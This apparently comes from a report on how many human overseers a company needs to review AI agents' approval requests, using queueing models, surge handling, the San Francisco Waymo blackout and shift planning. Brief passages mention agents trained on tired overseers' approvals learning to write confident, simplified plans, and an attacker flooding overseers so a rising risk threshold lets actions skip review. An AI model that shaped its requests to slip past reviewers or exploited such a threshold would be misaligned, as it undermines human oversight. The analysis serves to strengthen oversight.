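Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the damage lasts beyond a single session. People who supervise an automated system do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and her co-authors add that developers may train agents on users' approvals. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents could learn to write confident, simplified plans.

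Their position paper contains no new measurements. They address one objection, that people will adapt to agents as they did with search engines. They reply that users judge a search engine's results themselves, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a long plan that the overseer has to keep in mind. Anthropic's trial supports the claim that attention declines within a session, but there is still little evidence that overseers of agents lose skill over months or years.

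### When a quick approval suits the overseer

Careless approval may also be a sensible response to how an organisation shares the costs of mistakes. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, models doctors who can confirm an AI system's diagnosis or make their own. Confirming takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time, while an independent diagnosis takes ten minutes and is right 95% of the time. Using the Erlang C formula, Xiao finds that a company with 50 patients an hour would do best with five doctors if they confirm and nine if they diagnose independently.

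The doctors choose by comparing the extra effort with their own share of the expected loss. They confirm the AI's diagnosis as long as that share is at most

extra effort / (loss per error × difference in accuracy)

Xiao assumes that diagnosing independently takes $60 more effort than quick confirmation and is 5 percentage points more accurate, and that an error costs $2,000. Doctors therefore diagnose independently only if they bear more than 60% of the cost of an error. Making them bear that much would cost the company too much in legal and administrative expenses, so it sets their share at 40% and accepts quick confirmation.

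In the model, this choice is a net loss for patients and the company combined. Independent diagnosis would prevent 2.5 errors an hour, worth $5,000 in total. Four more doctors would cost $800 and the longer waits about $1,600, leaving a net benefit of about $2,600 an hour. The values are illustrative, but the calculation shows why hiring alone may not produce careful reviews. The length of the queue doesn't affect the doctors' choice in this model, whereas Bartolucci and Vivo's reviewer checks less when the queue is long. A company whose overseers approve too quickly therefore needs to find out whether they lack time or have no incentive to check carefully.

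### Giving each request an owner

The most direct way to restore ownership is to assign each request to a particular overseer on arrival, as the hospital did with patients, but this adds a long delay to short reviews. If the software assigns a department's requests to its thirteen overseers in strict rotation, one overseer may have three requests waiting while another has none, and the average wait rises from 29 seconds to 7.6 minutes. Even if ownership made reviews 17% shorter, agents would wait 2.9 minutes on average, and the wait and review together would take 7 minutes, compared with 5.5 when the team shares a queue.

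This was practical at the hospital because its doctors treated several patients at once, and treatment took up far more of each stay than the wait for a doctor did. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an overseer who handles one five-minute request at a time. Sending each new request to whoever has the fewest would recover most of the lost time, but it would also send more work to the fastest people, which would again give them a reason to slow down. Assignment on arrival therefore suits long investigations better than routine approvals.

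Showing people the shared queue costs much less than splitting it into separate ones. A manager can display how many requests are waiting, how many each overseer has completed and which request each person will receive next. Shunko and colleagues found that people on flat pay worked more slowly when they couldn't see the length of the queue, and the 2024 experiments also indicate that awareness of the workload is part of why people work faster in separate queues. However, a display that makes people hurry can also make them read less. Showing each person's completed requests adds to that risk, so a manager should publish those counts only alongside a measure of accuracy.

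A third design keeps small teams but lets them help one another, as the Dutch motoring association chose to do with its regional call centres. If each of the company's four teams of 13 serves its own department first, and passes a request on only when all 13 overseers are busy, requests wait no longer than in the pool of 52. By a rough calculation, about one request in seven would go to another team. If those took 20% longer because the overseer didn't know the department, the average review would lengthen by only 3%, well below the break-even point of 7.9%. Most work would still clearly belong to one team. A slow team could still leave work to its neighbours, so the company should record how much each team passes on.

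### Keeping overseers attentive

Planted test cases measure how often overseers catch requests they should refuse, which waiting times don't show. The software occasionally shows an overseer such a request and blocks the action whatever they answer. If 2% of a department's requests were tests, its load would rise from 10 to 10.2 erlangs and the average wait from 29 seconds to 34. Each overseer would see about three tests every two shifts. After a five-day week, the manager would know the team's detection rate to within about ten percentage points. One person would take almost three weeks to see 20 tests, and the manager would then know their detection rate only to within about 22 points, so it would be unfair to discipline someone over a few misses.

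Mitchell and colleagues suggest using missed tests to decide when someone needs a break, a different task or more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a manager could later use the results to judge performance. Overseers under that pressure might learn to recognise the tests instead of reading every request. Varying the tests and reporting only team results would reduce both problems, but would also make it harder to find the person who needs help.

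If every overseer took a ten-minute break after every 50 requests, a department with 120 requests an hour would have an average of only 0.4 people away. Anthropic's trial did not test whether a break restores attention, so a manager would have to compare detection rates before and after breaks. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Both take time away from the queue, and rotation may send people to requests they know less well.

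A cap on utilisation protects overseers from long periods of overload. With a load of 40 erlangs, an 80% cap requires 50 people instead of 45, which costs another €200 an hour. Hospital research supports some limit. Kuntz, Mennicken and Scholtes (2015), in *Stress on the Ward*, argue that safety can worsen suddenly once a hospital has used up its spare capacity and emergency measures, because staff then have to ration care and stress makes them more likely to make mistakes. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* finds that at very high occupancy staff can no longer compensate by working harder, and patients stay longer.

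Neither study gives a safe percentage for people who supervise AI agents. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* estimates that bringing in flexible staff at busy times could have saved the hospitals it studied up to $138 million over 23 months, so extra people on call may be cheaper than a permanently larger team. A cap on workload does little about approval fatigue, since a lightly loaded overseer can still lose concentration after 50 nearly identical prompts. Fewer trivial requests would reduce both workload and fatigue, provided an automatic check catches dangerous requests that look trivial.

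## Staffing for uncertain demand and sudden surges

Even a rested, attentive team falls behind if hundreds of agents ask for help at the same moment. Most of the staffing figures so far assume that requests form a Poisson process with a known average rate. Requests from AI agents often don't fit that assumption, and a team that looks large enough on an average day may then be far too small.

### Why requests cluster

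The shared models and software that can make several departments busy at once also make requests cluster within a single team. When a password expires, for example, every agent that needs it stops and asks the same question. Outside events such as a power cut can affect thousands of agents, and a single agent can send several questions at once if it has split its task into parts.

Clustering causes overdispersion, meaning the number of requests varies more than it would in a Poisson process. *Staffing many-server queues with autoregressive inputs* (Sun and Liu, 2020) cites a growing body of research, including a 2018 study by Mathijsen and co-authors, that finds overdispersion in call centres and other services.

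A manager can detect overdispersion by counting the requests in many periods of equal length and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. For a Poisson process the ratio is 1, whatever the length of the period. The table shows what the example company's four departments, which together send 480 requests an hour, would find under different kinds of clustering:

| | 1 minute | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 8-hour shift |
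|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rate differs by about 20% from day to day | 1.3 | 2.6 | 20 | 155 |
| Rate drifts by about 20% within minutes | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Requests arrive in groups of nine | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

If whole days are busy or quiet, the ratio keeps growing as the counting period gets longer. If the rate drifts but soon returns to normal, the ratio levels off. If requests come in groups, the ratio is high even over short periods. A manager who looked only at one-minute counts could easily miss the first two patterns.

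The counts should come from the same time of day on different days, because otherwise the ordinary daily rise and fall would look like overdispersion. A few dozen periods give only a rough estimate. With 50 periods, a Poisson process could easily produce a variance-to-mean ratio from 0.6 to 1.4.

### When the average rate is uncertain

Suppose the company expects 480 requests an hour but gets 400 on some days and 580 on others. Let c be the standard deviation of the daily rate divided by its mean. With unlimited overseers, the number of busy ones would then have a variance of

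R + c²R²

The first term is the chance variation of a Poisson process, and the second comes from not knowing the rate. If the load is 40 erlangs and c is 20%, the terms are 40 and 64, so the standard deviation is 10.2 instead of the 6.3 from Poisson variation alone.

Chance variation grows with √R, but the error in the forecast grows with R itself. The two are equal when R is 1/c², which is 25 erlangs here. Well above that load, safety staffing has to grow almost in proportion to R. The table uses the same service grade as before, 0.95, but multiplies it by the new standard deviation:

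| Load (R) | Spare people, rate known | Spare people, rate uncertain by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 6.0 | 9.7 |
| 400 | 19 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 30 | 192 |

Even this correction can be too small, because a team that is overloaded all day cannot catch up. If the daily load follows a bell curve, it will exceed 46 erlangs on nearly one day in four. On a day with a load of 48 erlangs, a pool of 46 overseers falls behind by 24 requests an hour. After eight hours, 192 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 21 minutes. With 50 overseers, the load exceeds the team's capacity on about one day in ten. Limiting such days to one in twenty requires 54 overseers.

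When the forecast error is this large, a manager can almost ignore chance variation and treat the problem like that of a newspaper seller who must buy stock before knowing the demand. Bassamboo, Randhawa and Zeevi took this approach to call centres in 2010, according to Sun and Liu. Suppose each request that times out unanswered costs €20. An extra overseer costs €40 an hour and can answer 12 requests in that time, which saves €240 if there is enough work. Hiring that person therefore saves money on average as long as the chance of enough work is above one in six. For the company's pool, that gives 48 overseers.

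Whitt's 2006 model also included uncertainty about how many staff would turn up. Absences matter less than the forecast here, because if the number present varied by 5%, the standard deviation would rise only from 10.2 to about 10.5.

A better forecast can reduce the number of spare people the pool needs. If the manager halved c to 10%, for example by learning about software updates in advance, the pool would need about seven instead of nearly ten.

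### When a busy spell lasts minutes or hours

In Sun and Liu's model, the request rate varies randomly but always tends back towards its average. The rate is autocorrelated, so if it is high now, it will probably still be high in a minute, but probably not tomorrow.

The effect on staffing depends on how long a busy spell lasts compared with a review. For requests that time out after an average wait equal to the mean review time, their result can be rewritten as

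variance = R + c²R² × D/(D + S)

where D is the typical length of a spell and S is the mean review time. If spells last much longer than a review, the fraction is close to 1 and the formula becomes the one for an uncertain daily rate. Very short spells average out before they affect many overseers. For a load of 40, five-minute reviews and a c of 20%:

| Length of a busy spell | Standard deviation | Spare people |
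|---|---|---|
| No variation in the rate | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 1 minute | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 5 minutes | 8.5 | 8.0 |
| 1 hour | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| All day | 10.2 | 9.7 |

Without timeouts there is no such simple formula, so Sun and Liu solved an equation numerically, aiming for 30% of requests to wait, and tested the answers by simulation. In this test, busy spells lasted about as long as a review, and the swings shrank from 32% of the rate at a load of 20 to 6% at a load of 500.

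| Load | Staff, ordinary square-root rule | Requests that waited | Staff, corrected rule | Requests that waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 | 48% | 26 | 32% |
| 100 | 109 | 45% | 112 | 34% |
| 500 | 519 | 46% | 527 | 32% |

Ignoring the swings in demand made about 50% more requests wait, but a few extra people were enough to fix this. When Sun and Liu made the swings ten times smaller, the rule that ignored them and the rule that accounted for them gave the same number of staff.

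The correction suits a team whose size can't change during the day. But autocorrelation also makes demand easier to predict, because after a busy ten minutes the next ten will probably be busy too. A manager who can call people in at short notice may therefore need fewer people constantly on duty.

### When requests arrive in groups

If an agent sends several questions at once, the load is the same as if it had sent them separately, but they compete for the same free overseers. When requests arrive in groups of n and review times are exponential, the variance of the number of busy overseers is

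R × (n + 1)/2

Groups of nine give a variance of 5R, so safety staffing must be √5, or about 2.2, times as large. The company's pool would need about 13 spare people instead of six. If every review took exactly five minutes, all nine in a group would also finish together, which would raise the variance to 9R and the number of spare people to 18.

The formula appears in *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2020), a paper on how many remote staff a fleet of driverless cars would need. In the system it describes, a car that is unsure of the road ahead sends its situation to a computer, which simulates many possible futures. A different person decides what the car should do in each future, and the car stores the answers before it reaches that stretch of road. A single request can therefore create hundreds of small jobs.

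The staff required grows in proportion to the size of the groups, but more slowly than the number of requests. Daw and colleagues calculated staffing for Los Angeles, where drivers cover more than twice as many miles as in Minneapolis, and for Minneapolis. They assumed that jobs last one minute and allowed all staff to be busy at once at most 0.1% of the time. Los Angeles needs 21.5 people for each job in a group and Minneapolis needs 11.7, or 2,150 and 1,170 people for groups of 100 jobs.

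They conclude that remote teams are much more efficient than a safety driver in every car. With 1,000 taxis, even if jobs arrived in groups of 500, a remote team would need no more people than one per car. But they assumed that cars ask for help only as often as test cars handed control back to a human in 2018, which for Waymo was once every 11,154 miles. At that rate, the four million miles Waymo's cars now drive each week would produce about 360 requests. Waymo would hardly keep 70 people on duty around the clock for so few requests, so its cars almost certainly ask far more often.

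Their staffing figures also treat requests from different cars as independent. A power cut in San Francisco showed what happens when they aren't.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an overseer to confirm that it is safe to go. They must wait for the answer, which most of their requests don't require. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a statement Waymo published three days later, the company began asking for confirmation as a precaution when its fleet was small, and this had worked in smaller outages.

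In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how the queue built up. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side:

- **12:00 pm** The first traffic lights fail. Waymo's cars cope without notable problems for several hours.
- **2:20 pm** Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way for other crews.
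- **5:00 pm** Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down.
- **5:14 pm** An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays it by 40 minutes.
- **5:43 pm** A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later.
- **5:55 pm** Waymo suspends its service and starts to clear cars off the streets.
- **6:00 to 8:00 pm** The city receives the largest number of reports about stuck cars.

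Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Many cars stopped more than once, so fewer cars stalled than the 1,500-plus that KQED and others reported. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stopped cars were stuck in traffic rather than waiting at a dark signal. The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully.

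The emergency telephone line failed at the same time. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, including the 53-minute call, and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents with driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. There had been warning signs in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to the same line without getting an effective response.

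The published numbers don't fully explain the overload. If each confirmation takes a minute, 70 overseers could handle 1,593 in about 23 minutes. Waymo hasn't said how many requests it received, and there may have been many times more requests than long stops. Perhaps only some overseers were certified to answer them, or the software handled the queue badly. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested a queue problem in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, before the company had explained what happened. He has seen robotaxi companies with poor systems for ranking and assigning requests, which can make delays compound.

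Smith also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. In the machine-repair model, a stopped agent sends no more requests, which limits how long the queue gets. But a stopped robotaxi can hold up the cars behind it and create more work for the overseers. The order in which overseers answer requests then matters, because one car may have to move before any of the others can.

At a regulator's conference in January, Waymo blamed the backlog of requests but would not say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo published the figures three weeks later. At a city hearing on 2 March, the company apologised. It hadn't stopped the service sooner, The Voice of San Francisco reported, because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations and because the electricity company's estimates of when power would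 return had been too optimistic.

Waymo has since added an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can now also mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars about the outage and reduces the number of requests. Waymo says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't tell the hearing how many people it had added. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo has also introduced a system for ranking operational problems by priority. Bilal Mahmood, the city supervisor who called the hearing, wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce greatly in an emergency.

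A larger workforce would not be enough in the worst cases. In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considers a future in which all cars in the United States drive themselves. He uses Erlang C to estimate that 19,072 remote operators could support the whole country if each car needed help once every 397 hours and each request took five minutes. But if the authorities locked down Boston, as they did after the 2013 marathon bombing, and this time closed roads on the digital maps that cars use, about 147,000 cars could need a remote driver at once. That is nearly eight cars for every operator in the country.

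The real gap would be even larger. The average national load in this example is only about 2,400 erlangs, so most of the 19,072 would probably be off shift. Also, a car that needs someone to drive it occupies that person for the rest of the trip, which may take much longer than five minutes.

### How long a backlog lasts

The company's pool of 46 overseers has a load of 40 erlangs and normally keeps waits to 13 seconds. Suppose a faulty update makes the agents send 1,500 extra requests in ten minutes. That is about three per agent, which is possible if each agent is running several sub-tasks.

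The overseers can complete 552 requests an hour, but 480 ordinary ones continue to arrive each hour, so they can handle only 72 of the extra ones an hour. After the ten minutes, 1,488 requests are waiting. If overseers take the oldest first, a new request waits 2.7 hours, and the queue takes almost 21 hours to clear.

Clearing it in one hour would take 164 overseers, or 118 more than usual. Keeping them on duty all year would cost over €41 million, and many agents would still wait most of an hour. No reasonable amount of safety staffing covers an event like this, so the company needs other ways to shrink the queue:

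| Response | Time to clear the queue | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 hours | Long waits |
| 40 extra people after 30 minutes | 3.1 hours | Standby pay |
| Pause half of the agents' other work | 4.8 hours | Lost work |
| Pause all of it | 2.7 hours | More lost work |
| Safe default for 1,200 of the extra requests | 4.0 hours | Unfinished tasks |
| One answer for 1,350 of them | 1.9 hours | One mistake repeated many times |
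| Raise the asking threshold so that new requests halve | 4.8 hours | Actions that nobody reviews |

**On-call staff** are much cheaper than permanent staff. Keeping 40 people on standby at €5 an hour would cost about €1.8 million a year. But they arrive late, and delay may do the most harm in the first half hour. They also need enough practice to review requests well. A Waymo manager told the March hearing that the company can already increase the supply of overseers when demand rises, yet the queue still got out of control in December.

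**Pausing agents** stops new requests but leaves existing ones in the queue, so it works best before a surge. When a storm flooded San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo had already reduced its fleet and paused service around 11 am (The Machine Record, 2026, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Several cars still got stuck and blocked traffic (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). There is no public information on how quickly overseers answered requests that day.

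**A safe default** lets an agent leave the queue without an answer, for example by saving its work and undoing the last step. The default has to be safe in the situation that caused the surge. Stopping a car is usually cautious, but in the blackout stopped cars blocked junctions and an ambulance. Smith argues that a car has not reached a safe state if it simply pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't. Waymo later directed its cars to pull over and park, which was a better default.

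**Giving one answer to many requests** saves the most time when the requests have the same cause. With Waymo's new blackout marking, staff describe the situation once, and the cars no longer have to send a request at every dark signal. In the example, overseers would check a sample of 50 requests individually before applying the same answer to 1,350 others. Even if the answer was right for all 50, it could still be wrong for up to about 6% of the rest, or around 80 requests. A shared answer is therefore more suitable for reversible actions.

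It also requires staff to recognise the cause. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting situations they have no script for. Preparing for blackouts would not have helped with floods. Staff can spot a new common cause more easily from the request types in the log.

All these responses depend on noticing the surge early. The pool normally receives 40 requests in five minutes. An alert set at 80 requests in five minutes would rarely go off by chance, even with an uncertain daily rate, but it would detect this surge in less than half a minute. In San Francisco, nearly an hour passed between the rise in requests and the suspension of the service.

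The responses also work well together. If the company pauses half of the agents' other work and then finds one answer that covers 1,350 requests, the overseers can clear the rest in under half an hour.

### Asking people less often when the queue is long

Raising the asking threshold is the riskiest response in the table, because agents go ahead with actions that a person would normally have checked. *Operating Imperfect AI* nevertheless argues that some of this is optimal. In its model, the AI system gives each task a risk score and should send the task to a person if

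expected harm without review ≥ cost of the review + cost of making the queue longer

The last term depends on the backlog, because an extra request delays more of the others when the queue is long. As the queue grows, the threshold should therefore rise so that only the riskier tasks go to people. The paper proves this for any queue in which each additional waiting request does at least as much harm as the one before.

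In the company's backlog, one more request keeps the queue one request longer until it clears, which takes almost 21 hours. If a waiting agent costs €0.50 a minute, the extra delay costs about €620. An action with a 1% chance of causing €50,000 of damage has an expected harm of €500. Because this is less than the cost of the delay, the agent would go ahead without review under the model. On an ordinary day, a person would review the same action.

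If the company first paused half of the agents' other work, the queue would clear in 4.8 hours and the cost of the delay would fall to about €140. The model would then send the action to a person after all. Pausing agents, calling in staff and grouping requests all make careful review cheaper, so a company should try them before it raises the threshold.

A surge may also mean that the AI system has become less reliable. According to the paper, the threshold should then fall so that people check more tasks. This holds only if the added risk of errors outweighs the added harm from delay, because an unreliable system also lengthens the queue. After a faulty update, the company would have reasons both to lower the threshold and to raise it, a conflict it can avoid by pausing the affected agents.

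If safety rules require people to review more tasks than they can handle on average, no threshold can prevent both an endlessly growing queue and tasks that break the rules. The pool of 46 can complete 552 reviews an hour. Suppose 480 reviews an hour are normally mandatory, but 1,000 are when the model is unreliable. If the model is unreliable 10% of the time, the average is 532 and the pool can keep up in the long run, though with very long waits during the bad periods. At 15% the average is 558, and only more staff or fewer tasks would help.

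The paper tests its policy in a simulation with five reviewers and ten tasks a minute:

| Policy | Average cost | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 58.4 | 40.9% |
| Threshold depends on the queue | 27.0 | 4.7% |
| Threshold depends on the queue and the AI's reliability | 26.1 | 2.5% |

The 55% saving over a fixed threshold is unconvincing because the fixed threshold in the test was so high that the reviewers were busy only about 4% of the time. By the Erlang C formula, a fixed threshold of 0.28 would keep them busy 77% of the time and bring the cost to about 22, which is lower than the cost of the policy the paper calls optimal. The paper also gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 tasks a minute, but five people who each complete 1.2 tasks a minute can handle only six. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether a moving threshold saves anything, or how much.

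The model leaves out some safety risks as well. It assumes that reviewers never make mistakes, but tired people facing a long queue probably make more. It also assumes that the risk scores still predict well which tasks are dangerous, which is least certain when something unusual has happened. An attacker could exploit a rising threshold, just as they could exploit a timeout, by first flooding the overseers with harmless requests.

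A company that lets the threshold rise should therefore set a ceiling, as the paper's safety constraint does, and always send irreversible actions to a person. It should also log every action that skipped review because of the higher threshold, so overseers can check those actions once the queue is short again.

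## Staffing across the hours of the day

Much of the variation in demand for overseers follows the time of day, so managers can roster for it, unlike a surge caused by a power cut. Agents that people start from their desks send most of their requests during working hours, while agents that run unattended also send them at night. A manager therefore needs to work out how many overseers each part of the day requires and plan shifts that supply them.

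### One calculation per period

The usual method divides the day into periods of 15 minutes to an hour, takes the average request rate for each from past logs, and applies the Erlang C formula as if that rate had always held. Green, Kolesar and Soares (2001), in *Improving the Sipp Approach for Staffing Service Systems That Have Cyclic Demands*, call this the stationary independent period-by-period approach, or SIPP. It is "stationary" because the formula assumes a steady state, and "independent" because each period's calculation ignores any queue left over from the period before.

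SIPP works well when reviews take five to ten minutes, few requests have to wait and the rate changes little within a period, according to a survey by Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006), *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System*. The example company's five-minute reviews meet the first condition. Suppose the load on its shared pool still averages 40 erlangs but follows a sine wave, from 20 at midnight to 60 at noon. The load climbs fastest around 6 am, by about 5 erlangs an hour. It averages 40 between 5:30 and 6:30, which requires 46 overseers, but by 6:30 it has reached 42.6, which raises the mean wait from 13 seconds to 45. Half-hour periods would halve this underestimate of the load, and staffing each period for its highest rate would remove it.

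### How the method fails

Longer reviews cause a more serious problem, because the load then lags behind the arrivals and congestion peaks after requests do. *An improved heuristic for staffing telephone call centers with limited operating hours* (2003) attributes SIPP's understaffing at critical times mainly to this lag and to averaging the rate over each period. It proposes shifting the request rate later by one mean service time before applying the formula. A stricter version, "lag max", also uses the highest shifted rate in each period instead of the average.

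Ingolfsson, Cabral and colleagues tested SIPP and lag max on 27 deliberately difficult cases in *Combining Integer Programming and the Randomization Method to Schedule Employees*. Each simulated service was open for 12 hours, and demand peaked twice, falling to zero in between. The target was to serve at least 80% of customers immediately.

| Mean service time | Share of the day below target, SIPP | Share of the day below target, lag max |
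|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 28–52% | none |
| 30 minutes | 34–44% | 0–2% |
| 1 hour | 38–48% | 4–17% |

Few real teams face swings this sharp, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to a typical error rate. For the 15-minute services, lag max needed 3% to 17% more staff hours than SIPP, with the smallest increase when staffing could change every 15 minutes.

Much of SIPP's trouble came from scheduling people at the wrong times. In one case with half-hour services, the SIPP schedule used 954 staff hours and missed the target for over 40% of the day. Ingolfsson and colleagues found a schedule that met the target all day with 947.5 hours. Their program proposes a schedule, calculates the service level at five-minute intervals, adds staff where the level is too low and repeats. It can also account for how staffing in one period affects the next. For example, raising the number of people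 on duty in the first quarter-hour from eight to 28 cut the number needed in the second from 50 to 47.

Leftover queues matter most when a team is overloaded for part of the day. Green and colleagues give the example of a call centre with 180 staff where calls arrive faster than the staff can answer them from 7:30 am to 2:30 pm. The queue lasts until about 5 pm, and the longest wait is about 42 minutes, but SIPP would treat the afternoon as normal. *Staffing and scheduling under nonstationary demand for service* (Defraeye and Van Nieuwenhuyse, 2015) describes a variant of SIPP for such cases that carries each period's backlog into the next.

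### The load at a given moment

A more exact method calculates m(t), the offered load at time t, from the requests that have already arrived.

If nobody ever had to wait, a request that arrived u hours ago would still occupy an overseer if its review took longer than u. Adding up all past arrivals gives

m(t) = ∫ λ(t − u) × P(review time > u) du, for u from 0 to infinity

The area under P(review time > u) equals the mean review time S, so dividing by S turns the curve into a probability distribution. If Sₑ is a random time with that distribution, then

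m(t) = S × E[λ(t − Sₑ)]

where E means the average over all values of Sₑ. In a steady state, Sₑ is how long a review now in progress has already been running. Its mean is S(1 + c²)/2, where c², as before, measures how much review times vary. If every review takes exactly two hours, those in progress have been running for an hour on average, so the load lags requests by an hour. For exponential reviews Sₑ has the same distribution as the review time itself, and the lag is roughly S.

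A spreadsheet can calculate m(t) for exponential reviews from any forecast that holds the rate constant within each period. If a period lasts Δ hours, then

m at the end = λS + (m at the start − λS) × e^(−Δ/S)

The same relation can be written as a differential equation, dm/dt = λ(t) − m(t)/S. If requests follow a daily sine wave, λ(t) = λ̄ + A sin(2πt/24), the solution is

m(t) = λ̄S + AS/√(1 + γ²) × sin(2πt/24 − arctan γ), where γ = 2πS/24

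The load is therefore also a sine wave, but it is later and flatter than the wave of requests:

| Mean review time | Load peaks after requests by | Reduction in the swing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.02% |
| 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.8% |
| 2 hours | 1 hour 51 minutes | 11% |
| 8 hours | 4 hours 18 minutes | 57% |

This fits Green and Kolesar's finding that ignoring the lag still gives a good estimate of how high congestion peaks if services average half an hour or less and demand has a 24-hour cycle. However, the peak comes later than the estimate assumes.

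### Adding the safety staffing

As with constant demand, the number of busy overseers in an unlimited team follows a Poisson distribution, now with mean m(t), so the square-root rule carries over directly:

N(t) = m(t) + β√m(t)

For five-minute reviews, using m(t) instead of the current request rate changes the pool's load by less than half an erlang at any time of day. The difference is much larger if the pool handles two-hour investigations, which arrive at 10 an hour at midnight and 30 an hour at noon. The table uses a β of 0.95 and rounds to the nearest person:

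| Time | Request rate × S | Actual load, m(t) | Overseers without the lag | Overseers with the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 20 | 24.3 | 24 | 29 |
| 6 am | 40 | 31.8 | 46 | 37 |
| Noon | 60 | 55.7 | 67 | 63 |
| 6 pm | 40 | 48.2 | 46 | 55 |

A manager who ignored the lag would have nine people too many at 6 am and nine too few at 6 pm. Even without random variation, a queue would start to build just before 5 pm and last until about 2:30 am. A request that arrived at 10:30 pm would wait almost an hour.

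*Server Staffing to Meet Time-Varying Demand* (Jennings, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 1996) checked this kind of staffing against exact numerical solutions for exponential service times. The staffing kept the delay probability close to the target throughout the day, even when the arrival rate varied strongly. *Staffing of Time-Varying Queues to Achieve Time-Stable Performance* (Feldman, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2005) extended the result to callers who hang up. The researchers simulated a whole day thousands of times, set the staff at each moment to the smallest number that met the target, and repeated this until the staffing levels stopped changing. In the resulting schedules, the relation between β and the delay probability was almost the same as in a steady state. A manager can therefore choose β as if demand were constant and let m(t) account for the time of day.

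In these tests, staffing could change every tenth of a service time, which is 30 seconds for a five-minute review. Real teams change staffing less often, and Feldman and colleagues suggest staffing each period for its highest requirement. The method is less reliable if the team is overloaded for a long time, because m(t) leaves out any backlog. Green and colleagues recommend plain SIPP for services of about three minutes, the lagged version for about 30 minutes, and m(t) for about five hours.

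Their survey also describes a trial of the lagged method in a New York emergency department. One to three doctors were on duty at a time, and each patient took about 30 minutes of a doctor's time. The hospital couldn't afford all the recommended staff, but it moved some staff hours from weekends to weekdays and added 3% to the total. The share of patients who left without seeing a doctor fell by 23%, although visits rose by 6%. The study only compared the periods before and after the change, so it can't separate the effect of better timing from the effect of the added hours.

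Liu and Zhang (2025) point out that meeting a target at every moment can be too expensive, or even impossible. They instead limit the average wait of all customers over the day. This suits routine questions, but the daily average can be good even if waits are long at 3 am, when an agent may be asking about something dangerous.

### Fitting shifts to the requirement

People work whole shifts, so the team can't follow the curve exactly. In the pool with five-minute reviews, the load swings between 20 and 60 erlangs, and the requirement between 24 and 67 overseers. If staffing could change continuously, the pool would need about 1,100 overseer-hours a day, equivalent to 138 eight-hour shifts. Real shifts have to cover the highest requirement within them:

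| Shifts | Eight-hour shifts per day |
|---|---|
| Start at midnight, 8 am and 4 pm | 181 |
| Start at 4 am, noon and 8 pm | 169 |
| The same, plus 10 people from 8 am to 4 pm | 159 |

Moving the start times saves 12 shifts a day, and the overlapping shift saves 10 more. Some American police departments use an overlapping shift for the same reason. Green and colleagues report that emergency calls in New York peaked at about 10 pm, but many patrols went off duty at midnight, when calls were still frequent. Officers near the end of their shift apparently left jobs for the next shift.

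AI overseers could also have unfinished work when their shifts end, especially if reviews are long. If a department had a load of 10 erlangs and exponential reviews averaging two hours, ten people on average would be busy when a shift ended, and each would need another two hours on average to finish. The company has to pay overtime, have someone else read the case from the start, or stop giving people new cases late in the shift. With five-minute reviews the problem is negligible. Defraeye and Van Nieuwenhuyse note that many staffing models assume the unfinished job goes back to the queue, though in most real services the worker stays to complete it.

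### From 13 on duty to 78 employed

A department that needs 13 overseers around the clock has to fill 13 × 168 = 2,184 hours a week. At 40 paid hours each, that would take 55 people if they spent every paid hour answering requests. Managers use the term "shrinkage" for the share of paid time spent on other things.

The right figure depends on the employer and the country. In this example, each person is paid for 260 days a year but takes 35 days of annual leave and public holidays and is ill for eight. On each of the remaining 217 days, breaks take 45 minutes of the eight-hour shift, and training and meetings take 30. That leaves 6.75 hours a day, or 1,465 hours a year out of 2,080, so shrinkage is about 30%. The 13 posts need 113,880 hours a year, and

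113,880 / 1,465 = 78 people

Each post therefore takes six employees. The correct calculation divides the 55 people by the share of time that remains, 0.7, as Gans and colleagues do. Adding 30% to the 55 is a common mistake and gives only 71. With shrinkage of 20% the department would need 69 people, and with 40% it would need 91.

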